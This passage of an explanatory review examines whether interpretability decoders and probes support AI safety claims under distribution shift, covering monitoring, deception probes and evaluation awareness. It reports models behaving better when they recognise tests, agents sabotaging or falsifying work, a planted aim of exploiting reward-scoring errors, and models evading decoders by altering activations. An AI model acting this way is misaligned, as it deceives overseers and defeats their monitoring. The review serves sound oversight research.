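A decoder trained on a model's ordinary replies can do well by learning correlations. Researchers can make this harder by training it to predict what happens after someone changes the model. In the earlier example of models A and B, a decoder that relied on the correlation between the concept C and refusals would predict that switching C off prevents refusals, which is true of model B but not of model A.

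Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this with activation patching on pairs of simple factual prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". For each pair, they copied an activation from the run on the second prompt into the run on the first, at one token position and a block of layers, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a language model to predict these results from the prompt, the location of the patch and the copied activation.

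The subject model was Qwen3-8B. A trained copy predicted the full result correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for an untrained copy. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data, reached 54.1%. Part of the task is easy for any model that can read the activation, because if a patch from a prompt about Rome changes the answer, it will probably change it to Italy. Predicting whether a patch at that location will change the answer at all is harder. On a score that balances both kinds of error in that prediction, the trained Qwen reached 80.2 and Llama 73.9.

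Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computation. Llama's score suggests that most of the ability came from the training examples and general knowledge. Some of Qwen's advantage may also come from reading activations in a familiar format, because explainers in a related task did better when their activations resembled the subject model's.

Accuracy in predicting the results of patches is much better evidence about causes than accuracy on ordinary replies. But it covers only the kinds of change tested, which here were patches to short factual sentences. A decoder could also predict the result of a patch correctly without being able to describe what the model was computing, just as many different explanations fitted the XOR network. Li and colleagues write that in high-stakes cases people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

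### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Changing a prompt is much easier than changing an activation, and researchers can do it for almost any behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that does this automatically. It samples 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model looks for surprising behaviour in the replies. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

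In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the code returned numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30 replies. The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether particular edits would change particular behaviours, and used the experiments to determine the correct answers. The answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. They gave Opus the original conversation and, in some runs, access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

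None of the tools improved Opus's predictions for either of the two subject models. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change this, and neither did an overnight search in which Claude Fable 5 tried to find better prompts and settings for each tool. Opus used the information from the tools, and it sometimes helped, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the gains.

This may be because the tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature targeted by the edit and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among edits that changed a behaviour, only 0.6% of the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal link between the two. Opus had to guess at causes from concepts that appeared near each other.

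By contrast, the same tools have succeeded at finding secrets that researchers trained into a model. In those tests, the secret often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually something in the prompt, which Opus can already read. Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used their autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour, including the unexpected replies in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

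The result has limits. Opus could only read the subject model's activations, because changing them or the prompt would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a score was achievable. The activations may also contain the relationship between cause and behaviour in a form that current tools do not describe.

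Training on the outcomes worked better than consulting the tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on prompts from a new source, and did about as well as Opus reading the same conversation. A different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

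*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained its observer to reason before answering, using both CHIVE-style questions and multiple-choice questions about the assistant's next reply. This stage raised the observer's average AUC with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, but the observer scored 0.907 when it answered without reasoning. The two types of question were used together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

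Training models to explain behaviour gave less consistent results than training them to predict it. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the investigators' written explanations, then tested whether the models' own explanations helped another model predict the effects of edits. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

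Edits to a prompt also don't show what happens inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues say that by "explanation" they mean a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation. Suppose someone rewrites a harmful request as a harmless one. In model A, the rewrite changes the hidden factor S, which changes both the concept C and the reply. In model B, the rewrite switches off C, which changes the reply. The refusals end in both models, so even if a decoder predicted this perfectly, a researcher couldn't tell whether C caused it. To find out, the researcher has to change C while keeping the prompt the same.

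Many safety questions are about how the prompt affects the model's behaviour. If a team wants to know whether a model would have given dangerous advice to a user who had not claimed to be a doctor, it can delete the claim and run the model again, without looking at any activations. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that no clean edit exists for some of the questions developers most want to answer, such as whether an unspoken awareness of being tested changed how a model behaved. Making the test more realistic might reduce that awareness, but it would also change the situation the model was responding to.

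## Whether accuracy measured in testing carries over to deployment

Researchers measure a decoder's accuracy on cases they already have, while a safety claim is usually about cases nobody has collected yet. In the earlier example, a decoder that predicts refusals from the concept C is right 95% of the time in both models, although a hidden factor S controls refusals in model A and C controls them in model B.

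Suppose that after release, C is active just as often but for different reasons, so that in model A it agrees with S only 60% of the time instead of 95%. This could happen if C represented legal language and S represented harmful requests, and users included many lawyers asking innocent questions and many criminals who never mentioned the law. The decoder's accuracy would fall to 60% in model A. It would stay at 95% in model B, where refusals follow C 95% of the time regardless of why C is active. A safety team could not have determined which result to expect from any test on the original data.

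### A limit on how far accuracy can fall

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error after the cases change. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it is

error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ

The term d is the *divergence* between the two sets of cases. Any two classifiers of the same kind, such as two linear probes, may disagree at different rates in testing and in use. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the *joint error*, the lowest sum of the error rates in testing and in use that any single classifier of this kind can achieve. If λ is large, no such classifier works well in both settings.

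The proof compares the decoder, h, with the classifier that has the lowest joint error, h*. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in use than in testing, and in testing they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

A team can measure the error in testing directly. It can also estimate the divergence without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell test cases from real ones. But this requires a sample of real traffic, which the team may not have until after a limited release. Nobody can measure λ before deployment, because that requires the right answers for real cases.

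The table applies the bound to a decoder that predicts refusals from C. In the middle column, the activations also contain S, but the decoder doesn't use it.

| | Model A, only C readable | Model A, C and S readable | Model B, only C readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in testing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half the divergence | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Joint error λ | 45% | 0% | 10% |
| Upper limit on error in use | 50% | 40% | 15% |
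| Actual error in use | 40% | 40% | 5% |

When only C is readable, a team can't detect the problem from unlabelled traffic, because C is active in half of cases both before and after release. The problem lies entirely in λ. When S is readable too, a classifier that reads C and one that reads S disagree on 5% of test cases and 40% of real ones, and a team could notice this without labels. Monitoring traffic for changes therefore helps only if the activations contain whatever has changed.

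A tool can still work despite a large divergence, because the traffic may have changed in ways that don't affect the answer. The bound is also too loose to give a useful limit on a real decoder's error. For a linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers, the allowance for sampling error alone stays above 10 percentage points until a team has more than 200 million unlabelled cases from testing and as many from deployment.

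### Equal scores, different tools

A training process that could have produced a reliable tool may instead produce an unreliable one with the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

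Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed that fixes the random choices made during training. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the usual test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

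A larger classifier pretrained on far more images handled pixelation much better, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points when the researchers altered the contrast. The problem also appeared in a tool for detecting eye disease in diabetics. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on images from the four camera types used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth.

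D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. An earlier skin-cancer classifier had relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so any accurate classifier would have learned to use it, and retraining with another seed would not have helped. In an underspecified process, training could have produced a better model with the same test accuracy, and which model it produces depends on chance.

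An easy way to check a concept decoder is therefore to train several copies with different seeds and compare their answers on unusual cases. Disagreement would be a clear warning, but copies that agree may share a defect like the ink marks.

A pair of probes closely resembles the example of models A and B. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which a model knows whether a flag is 0 or 1 and has to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The true value and the required answer are the same with an ally but opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could have learned either one.

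On Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on conversations with allies under one system prompt with a probe from a different system prompt. Both were right on every held-out conversation with an ally under the first prompt. On the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, their AUCs for the true value were 0.080 and 0.986. Although the ally test did not distinguish the probes, one ranked the rival cases almost perfectly and the other ranked them almost perfectly backwards.

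A low score after a shift can also mislead. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model for deceiving rivals until it did so every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an average AUC of 0.006, but one trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the truth could still be read from the model. An auditor who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, though, and it may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt, which stated the flag's value. It also needed labelled examples of the deception, which a safety team will not have for a model it has not yet caught lying.

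### Relationships that survive a change of conditions

The decoder for model B keeps its accuracy because C causes the refusals. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this connection into a method for finding causes. If a set of predictors contains all the direct causes of an outcome, its relationship to the outcome should stay the same when other things change. The method has three steps:

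1. Collect labelled data under several different conditions, called environments.
2. For each possible set of predictors, test whether its relationship to the outcome is the same in every environment.
3. Keep only the predictors that belong to every set that passes.

Suppose a team has labelled cases from before and after the release of models A and B. In model A, the refusal rate when C is active drops from 95% to 60% after release, so C fails the test. In model B it stays at 95%, so C passes. Passing isn't quite enough to count C as a cause, because model B's overall refusal rate also stays at 50%, so an explanation that uses no predictors would pass too. The team also needs an environment in which C is active at a different rate. If C were active in 80% of cases, refusals in model B would rise to 77%, and only C could account for the change.

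The method's two main assumptions are that the change of environment does not act directly on the outcome and that no hidden factor influences both the outcome and its predictors. New safety training would probably violate the first, because it changes how a model decides whether to refuse. The environments must also differ. Peters and colleagues point out that if they are all identical, many sets of predictors can pass and the method may identify nothing, however many cases there are.

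Their method also starts from named variables, whereas an activation is a list of unlabelled numbers. In 2019, other researchers proposed invariant risk minimisation, which tries to learn the stable features directly. It looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, in the simplest, linear case, invariant risk minimization succeeds only if there are more training environments than unreliable features. If an activation contained 100 unreliable features, a team would need labelled data from at least 101 environments. With fewer, a classifier that uses only unreliable features can have a lower training error than the best stable one. In the non-linear case, a classifier can be almost indistinguishable from the ideal one during training and then be wrong nearly every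 time once the unreliable correlations reverse. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of the method can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can do worse than ordinary training.

Experimental results face a similar difficulty when researchers apply them to new cases. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a result *transportable* if researchers can compute what it would be in a new population from the original experiment and observations of that population. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and someone wants to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is a weighted average:

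effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

The same calculation applies to steering a model. Suppose an edit to the activations prevents harmful replies to 90% of short prompts and 50% of long ones. On a test set with 80% short prompts, it succeeds 82% of the time. If 20% of prompts in deployment are short, the expected success rate is 58%.

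Whether this adjustment is right depends on why the populations differ. In a second version of the example, the trial records language skill instead of age. Skill reflects age, which nobody measured, but has no influence on the treatment's effect. The original result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn languages younger, but not if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that "transportability is a causal, not statistical notion." Prompt length could similarly be a stand-in for something unmeasured. If long prompts in the test set are pasted documents and long prompts in deployment are records of an agent's work, adjusting for length could give the wrong answer.

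Pearl and Bareinboim also describe how a predictor can fail once people act on it. If cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies will sell drugs that lower cholesterol, and the relationship between the two may change. Similarly, training a model against a decoder can make the decoder unreliable, because the model may learn to change its activations instead of its behaviour.

### Whether success under many shifts implies understanding

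The best support for the idea that competence implies understanding is a theorem from Google DeepMind in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The theorem applies to an agent that makes a decision and receives a score. A decoder is such an agent if its decision is whether to predict a refusal and its score is its accuracy. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one.

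"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" treats a distribution shift as an intervention on the environment, such as setting a variable to a fixed value, reversing it or adding noise. It proves that if an agent has no regret under any mixture of such interventions, meaning it always scores as well as possible, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences its score. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these shifts.

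Models A and B illustrate why this is true. Suppose someone switches C on in every case, and only 30% of requests are harmful. A decoder given this information should predict compliance for model A, where refusals depend on harm, and refusal for model B, where they depend on C. To give the right answer for each model under changes like this, a decoder must represent the difference between them. The proof mixes interventions in varying proportions and finds the points at which the agent's best decision switches. Those points reveal the environment's probabilities and causal links.

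The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment that determines its score. This is true of a decoder that only makes predictions, but not of an alarm that ends the conversation.
- The best decision depends on how common different situations are. This excludes tasks in which the agent's input always settles the right answer.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
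- The agent does well under interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe.
- The environment is not one of a set of finely tuned exceptions, which has measure zero.

Richens and Everitt expect that the first assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The third assumption makes the result stronger, because an agent that can handle unannounced shifts can also handle announced ones. The fourth assumption is the demanding one.

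They reach a conclusion similar to that of Huang and colleagues, writing that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'," where "understanding" means having a causal model. For decoders, the important word is "robust". Most of the scores for Huang and colleagues' decoder came from cases without interventions. Naming injected concepts was a better test of robustness, but it covered only one kind of change to one layer. The theorem requires low regret under all such changes, and 95% accuracy on ordinary replies from model A falls far short of that condition.

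The result also depends on which variables the shifts cover. For example, accuracy under every change to the prompt would require a causal model of how prompts affect replies, but not of the activations in between. Even if a decoder met every condition, its causal model would be implicit in its predictions as a whole, and someone would have to extract it by asking many questions about many shifts.

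So the theorem does support "competence implies understanding", but for a kind of competence that no one has yet measured in a concept decoder.

### Probes and decoders on unfamiliar cases

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether a tool built on recognisable concepts copes better with new conditions than one built on raw numbers. They trained probes on 113 classification tasks. Some probes used a sparse autoencoder's entries, and others used the activations directly. For eight of the tasks, they also prepared 300 test cases each that differed from the training data, for example because the text was translated or historical figures were replaced with cartoon characters.

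The autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on these cases. To find out why, the researchers looked at the entries the probes relied on. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, one of the eight main entries was for mentions of living rooms, but another was for materials used in scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the entries by relevance and kept only the top one. This raised the AUC on the shifted cases by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, so irrelevant entries seem to explain some of the failure but probably not most of it.

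Joshi and colleagues interpret the result as a failure of identification. They think the training data did not determine which entries would remain reliable, and a good label could not make up for that. They see this as a reason to improve how researchers train and evaluate autoencoders, not to abandon them.

Probes for deception have had mixed results. Jayabahu cites probes from 2025 that were trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception held out from training. But probes of this type performed poorly when *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) applied them to a wider range of deception datasets. The paper attributes this to the variety of things that count as deception, and recommends probes for particular kinds. According to Jayabahu, the choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in these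 probes' AUC.

Training the subject model further can have an even larger effect. In another study that Jayabahu cites, researchers trained four models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, without penalising anything the probes detected. On unfamiliar material, the probes' average AUC fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. The standard deviation was 0.261, so some probes still worked, while others mostly ranked honest cases as more deceptive than deceptive ones. A probe validated on one version of a model may need to be validated again after each round of training.

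*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports the most encouraging results. It trained probes to detect falsehoods on a dataset of about 153,000 examples, then used them to monitor agents that were sabotaging their work. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless steps would trigger an alarm, the best probe on every agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a language model monitor or the agent's own reports did. The probes' lead was smaller when measured by AUC, and they led on two of the three largest models.

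Falsehood and sabotage are different enough that this result is real evidence of transfer, but how well a probe transferred depended on its design. On Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, two designs reached an AUC of 0.98, while another trained on the same data reached only 0.89. A team with no examples of sabotage would have had to choose a design without knowing which ones transferred better.

### When the model can recognise a test

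Evaluation awareness differs from most distribution shifts because the subject model may itself detect the shift and behave better in tests than in deployment. Adding more tests does not help if the model recognises those too.

Ben-David and colleagues' bound suggests how large the problem could be. A model that can tell tests from real use contains a classifier that separates the two, which sets a minimum for the divergence between them. If the classifier labels 90% of tests and 10% of real conversations as tests, half the divergence is at least 0.8. The bound then allows an error rate of 80% or more in use, even for a decoder that made no mistakes in testing.

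Developers usually look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, so they miss any awareness the model does not mention. A decoder might detect unmentioned awareness from the model's activations, but to check the decoder, researchers need to know when the model really recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem with a *model organism*, a model that researchers deliberately give some property to study it.

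Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on more than 160,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The researchers then used the symbol as a label for whether the model believed it was being evaluated in each conversation.

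How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when they told the model in the system prompt that this was an evaluation. When they told the model that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried.

The team then tested whether linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write. The team built all three kinds of tool on the original Qwen model, so none had any information about what the symbol meant.

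| Tool | Median AUC of its best version |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.717 |
| Activation oracles | 0.632 |

These figures are medians over four datasets, and the researchers picked the best version of each tool after comparing the results, so they somewhat overstate how well the tools perform. The model the oracle was built from reached 0.580 without the oracle's special training.

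One probe had an AUC of 0.931 on a set of reasoning puzzles but 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, on real conversations with a chatbot. The puzzle prompts all began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A team that tested the probe only on the puzzles might have believed it had found a detector for evaluation awareness.

The study involved only one model, and the symbol mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question, not the suspicions about a user's motives that the original Qwen sometimes expressed. In a staged scenario about an agent that might act against its employer, the symbol almost never appeared, even when the prompt identified it as an evaluation. The tools may therefore do better or worse on the kind of awareness that matters most for safety tests. Some of their errors could also come from moving them from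 the original model to the retrained one.

Even so, the task was easier in some ways than the real one, because the cues were obvious and the model was about to signal its awareness openly. An AUC of about 0.7 is too low for a developer to reliably separate the tests the model recognised from those it did not. Developers cannot rely on the model's written reasoning instead. Donnelly and colleagues cite findings by the UK AI Security Institute that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests much more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

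### Rare failures and false alarms

Even if the test cases were a perfect random sample of real traffic and the model could not distinguish them from real traffic, testing would still leave considerable uncertainty about rare events.

If a model fails with probability p in each case, the chance of observing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this by setting the chance to 5%:

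(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after n tests with no failures is 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. The same limit applies to a decoder that has made no mistakes so far.

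Rare events also make accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms. Take a detector with 99% sensitivity, which means it flags 99% of true cases, and 99% specificity, which means it stays silent on 99% of harmless ones. If a model behaves deceptively in one case per 10,000, a million cases would contain:

| | Number of cases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

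Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and harmless cases, 99% of the same detector's alarms would have been right. The only difference is the proportion of cases that are deceptive. This is one kind of shift that a team can correct for in advance if it knows roughly how common the behaviour is.

Real detectors can do much worse than 99%, even with a high AUC. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified work on records of Gemini agents, using activations from a smaller model that processed the same records. Its AUC was 0.979. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If one run in 10,000 were falsified and 1% of harmless runs set off an alarm, about one alarm in 500 would come from a falsified run. The true proportion would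 probably be lower, because a run contains many turns and each could set off a false alarm.

A detector with so many false alarms can still be useful. In the table, a flagged case is nearly 100 times as likely to be deceptive as an average one. If a team runs the flagged cases through a second check that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 98 deceptive and 100 harmless cases remain, so roughly half of the final alarms are right. But two tools that read the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so the second would remove fewer false alarms.

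For half of its alarms to be correct, a single detector could raise a false alarm in only about one of every 10,000 harmless cases. To show that it met this standard, a team would need, by the rule of thumb, to test it on around 30,000 harmless cases that resemble the real traffic and get no false alarms.

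## Which safety claims prediction can support

Economists have worked out when a decision needs only a good forecast, and their account fits some of the claims developers want to make about models. For example, a detector that raises many false alarms can still be worth running if alarms are easy to check and missing a real case would do serious harm. Developers can judge this without knowing why an alarm went off.

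### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. A policymaker facing a drought is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worthwhile only if the dance causes rain. Someone who sees clouds is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work, and for that they only need to know whether rain is likely, whatever causes it.

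Let X be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff has two parts:

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first part is the decision's direct effect. Its size depends on Y, since an umbrella is useful only in the rain, so the person deciding has to predict Y. The second part is the causal effect the decision has by changing Y. An umbrella does not change the weather, so ∂Y/∂X is zero and only the prediction is left. Only the causal part is left for a rain dance, which has no direct benefit, so ∂π/∂X is zero.

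Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They used American Medicare records to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. In that period, 4.2% of all patients died, but among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died. A doctor doesn't need to know why these patients die to conclude that many of them would gain little from the operation. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may have caused some of them, in which case ∂Y/∂X would not be zero.

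Acting on the forecast also has a downside. In a simulation, the researchers gave the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients at lower risk. This avoided 10,512 futile operations but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Even so, the gains from better forecasts can be large. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) estimates the return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and describes each as a "free lunch".

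Flagging a model's output is an umbrella problem. The model has already written the output, so sending it to a reviewer cannot change whether it is harmful. Suppose a review costs c, an undetected harmful output costs L, and reviewers always recognise harm when they see it. If the output is harmful with probability p, then

expected gain from a review = p × L − c

and the review is worthwhile whenever p is greater than c/L. In the earlier example of falsified work by AI agents, only about one alarm in 500 was right. Reviewing those alarms would still pay if missing a falsified run cost more than 500 times as much as a review.

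A team that follows this rule needs probabilities that are accurate on real traffic. A team that can review only 100 outputs a day just needs to rank the outputs by how likely they are to be harmful and start at the top. But ranking by probability is best only if reviewing any harmful output does the same amount of good. Kleinberg and colleagues checked a similar assumption by looking for signs that the riskiest patients also had the most to gain from surgery, and found none. The assumption could fail for AI outputs if reviewers easily recognise instructions for a weapon but overlook subtle sabotage in a long program.

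Deciding what to flag is no longer purely a matter of prediction once flagging changes what people or models do. For example, attackers who learn which requests set off a probe will reword them, so a forecast made before the change may be wrong.

### The evidence each claim needs

Repairing a model is useful only if the repair changes the model's behaviour. The table lists the evidence needed for the four kinds of claim developers most want to make.

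| Safety claim | Evidence it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This output should be flagged | Accuracy on real traffic, at the threshold the team will use | The decision depends on whether the output is harmful, not on why the score rose. |
| This caused the behaviour, and removing it will fix it | An intervention on the supposed cause, then fresh tests of the repaired model | Something that merely accompanies the cause can predict the behaviour just as well, and removing it would change nothing. |
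| The model has no hidden aim | A search with a known, high rate of finding hidden aims of the kind in question | Finding nothing is informative only if the search would probably have found an aim that was there. |
| The model will be safe in deployment | Low failure rates on realistic cases, evidence that the model behaves the same when it does not recognise a test, and monitoring after release | Accuracy on test cases covers only conditions that resemble the tests. |

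Predictive accuracy is nearly sufficient for the claim about flagging. It contributes to the others, but each needs something more.

The claim about hidden aims shows how much the detection rate matters. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and its search finds such an aim 15% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. That is about the rate at which auditors with Anthropic's decoder found the aim planted in Claude Haiku 3.5. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim becomes

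(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

The team has learned very little. With a detection rate of 90%, the same result would have reduced the chance to 1.1%. Ten searches at 15% would reduce it to 2.1%, but only if the searches were independent, and a decoder that misses an aim once may miss it every time. In their work on Haiku, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an autoencoder reading a layer just before the model's midpoint could reveal the aim, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored the model's answers during training. Autoencoders reading a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but not the aim behind them. A team using the later layer could have repeated its search many times without finding the aim.

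### Success on tasks or full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim for anything beyond success at tasks like these. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a safety goal, called a North Star, and picks a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. If the North Star is to stop models acting differently when tested, the proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in one current model. The team tries simple methods first and turns to complicated ones only if those fail.

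Nanda's team takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, and the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the direction from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. Nanda's team concludes that useful work is possible with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

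The team also draws on its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few active entries, but could not say what a better score was good for. It learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on autoencoder entries would cope better with unfamiliar data. That prediction was largely false. The team still considers complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach", partly because networks compensate when researchers disable a component. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda suggested that identifying most of a model's concepts most of the time would still help if other techniques filled the gaps.

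In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding. He compares it to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers inspect a program as it runs. Programmers who instead print out a few values at a time can easily form a misleading picture, and they often discover several wrong assumptions at once when they switch to a debugger. Gao expects full understanding to matter most when a model's outward behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, as it might if the model were scheming.

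Gao's other argument concerns future systems, which will probably be unlike today's. People who know why a safety method works can judge which changes would break it, but if they know only that it works, they may get no warning before it fails.

The difficulty is that full understanding is far away. Gao writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Researchers have made progress on weaker tests. Gao's team can explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a well-known 2022 explanation of a comparably simple behaviour used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. But the team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret rather than explaining an existing one. A reader who replied to Gao's post doubted that full understanding is attainable at all, because a fully reliable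 answer about a model has to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it, and no person can keep track of that much detail. Others are still pursuing it. *Returning to ARC* describes the Alignment Research Center's plan to find mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and use them to detect misalignment.

Joshi and colleagues share Gao's worry about methods that work for unknown reasons. In reply to the pragmatic view, they argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

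Suppose a detector of real deception and a detector of admissions would each pass the benchmark 95% of the time. Passing is then no evidence about which of the two a team has built. Now suppose the team adds models that lie without admitting it, and the detector of admissions would pass this harder benchmark only 5% of the time, while the detector of real deception would still pass 95% of the time. The detector of real deception is now 19 times as likely to pass, so passing is evidence that the team has built that one. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right that the value of a proxy depends on which rivals it excludes, but a team can often improve the proxy without fully understanding the model.

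The two positions overlap in other ways. Nanda's team counts predictions about interventions as proxy tasks, such as the prediction that deleting a certain direction should make a model comply with requests it normally refuses. Joshi and colleagues accept that some tasks need less identification than others. Sorting outputs into two classes only requires a set of concepts that keeps the classes separable by a linear probe, so blending honesty and formality does no harm. Steering requires finding the right group of related concepts, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating individual concepts.

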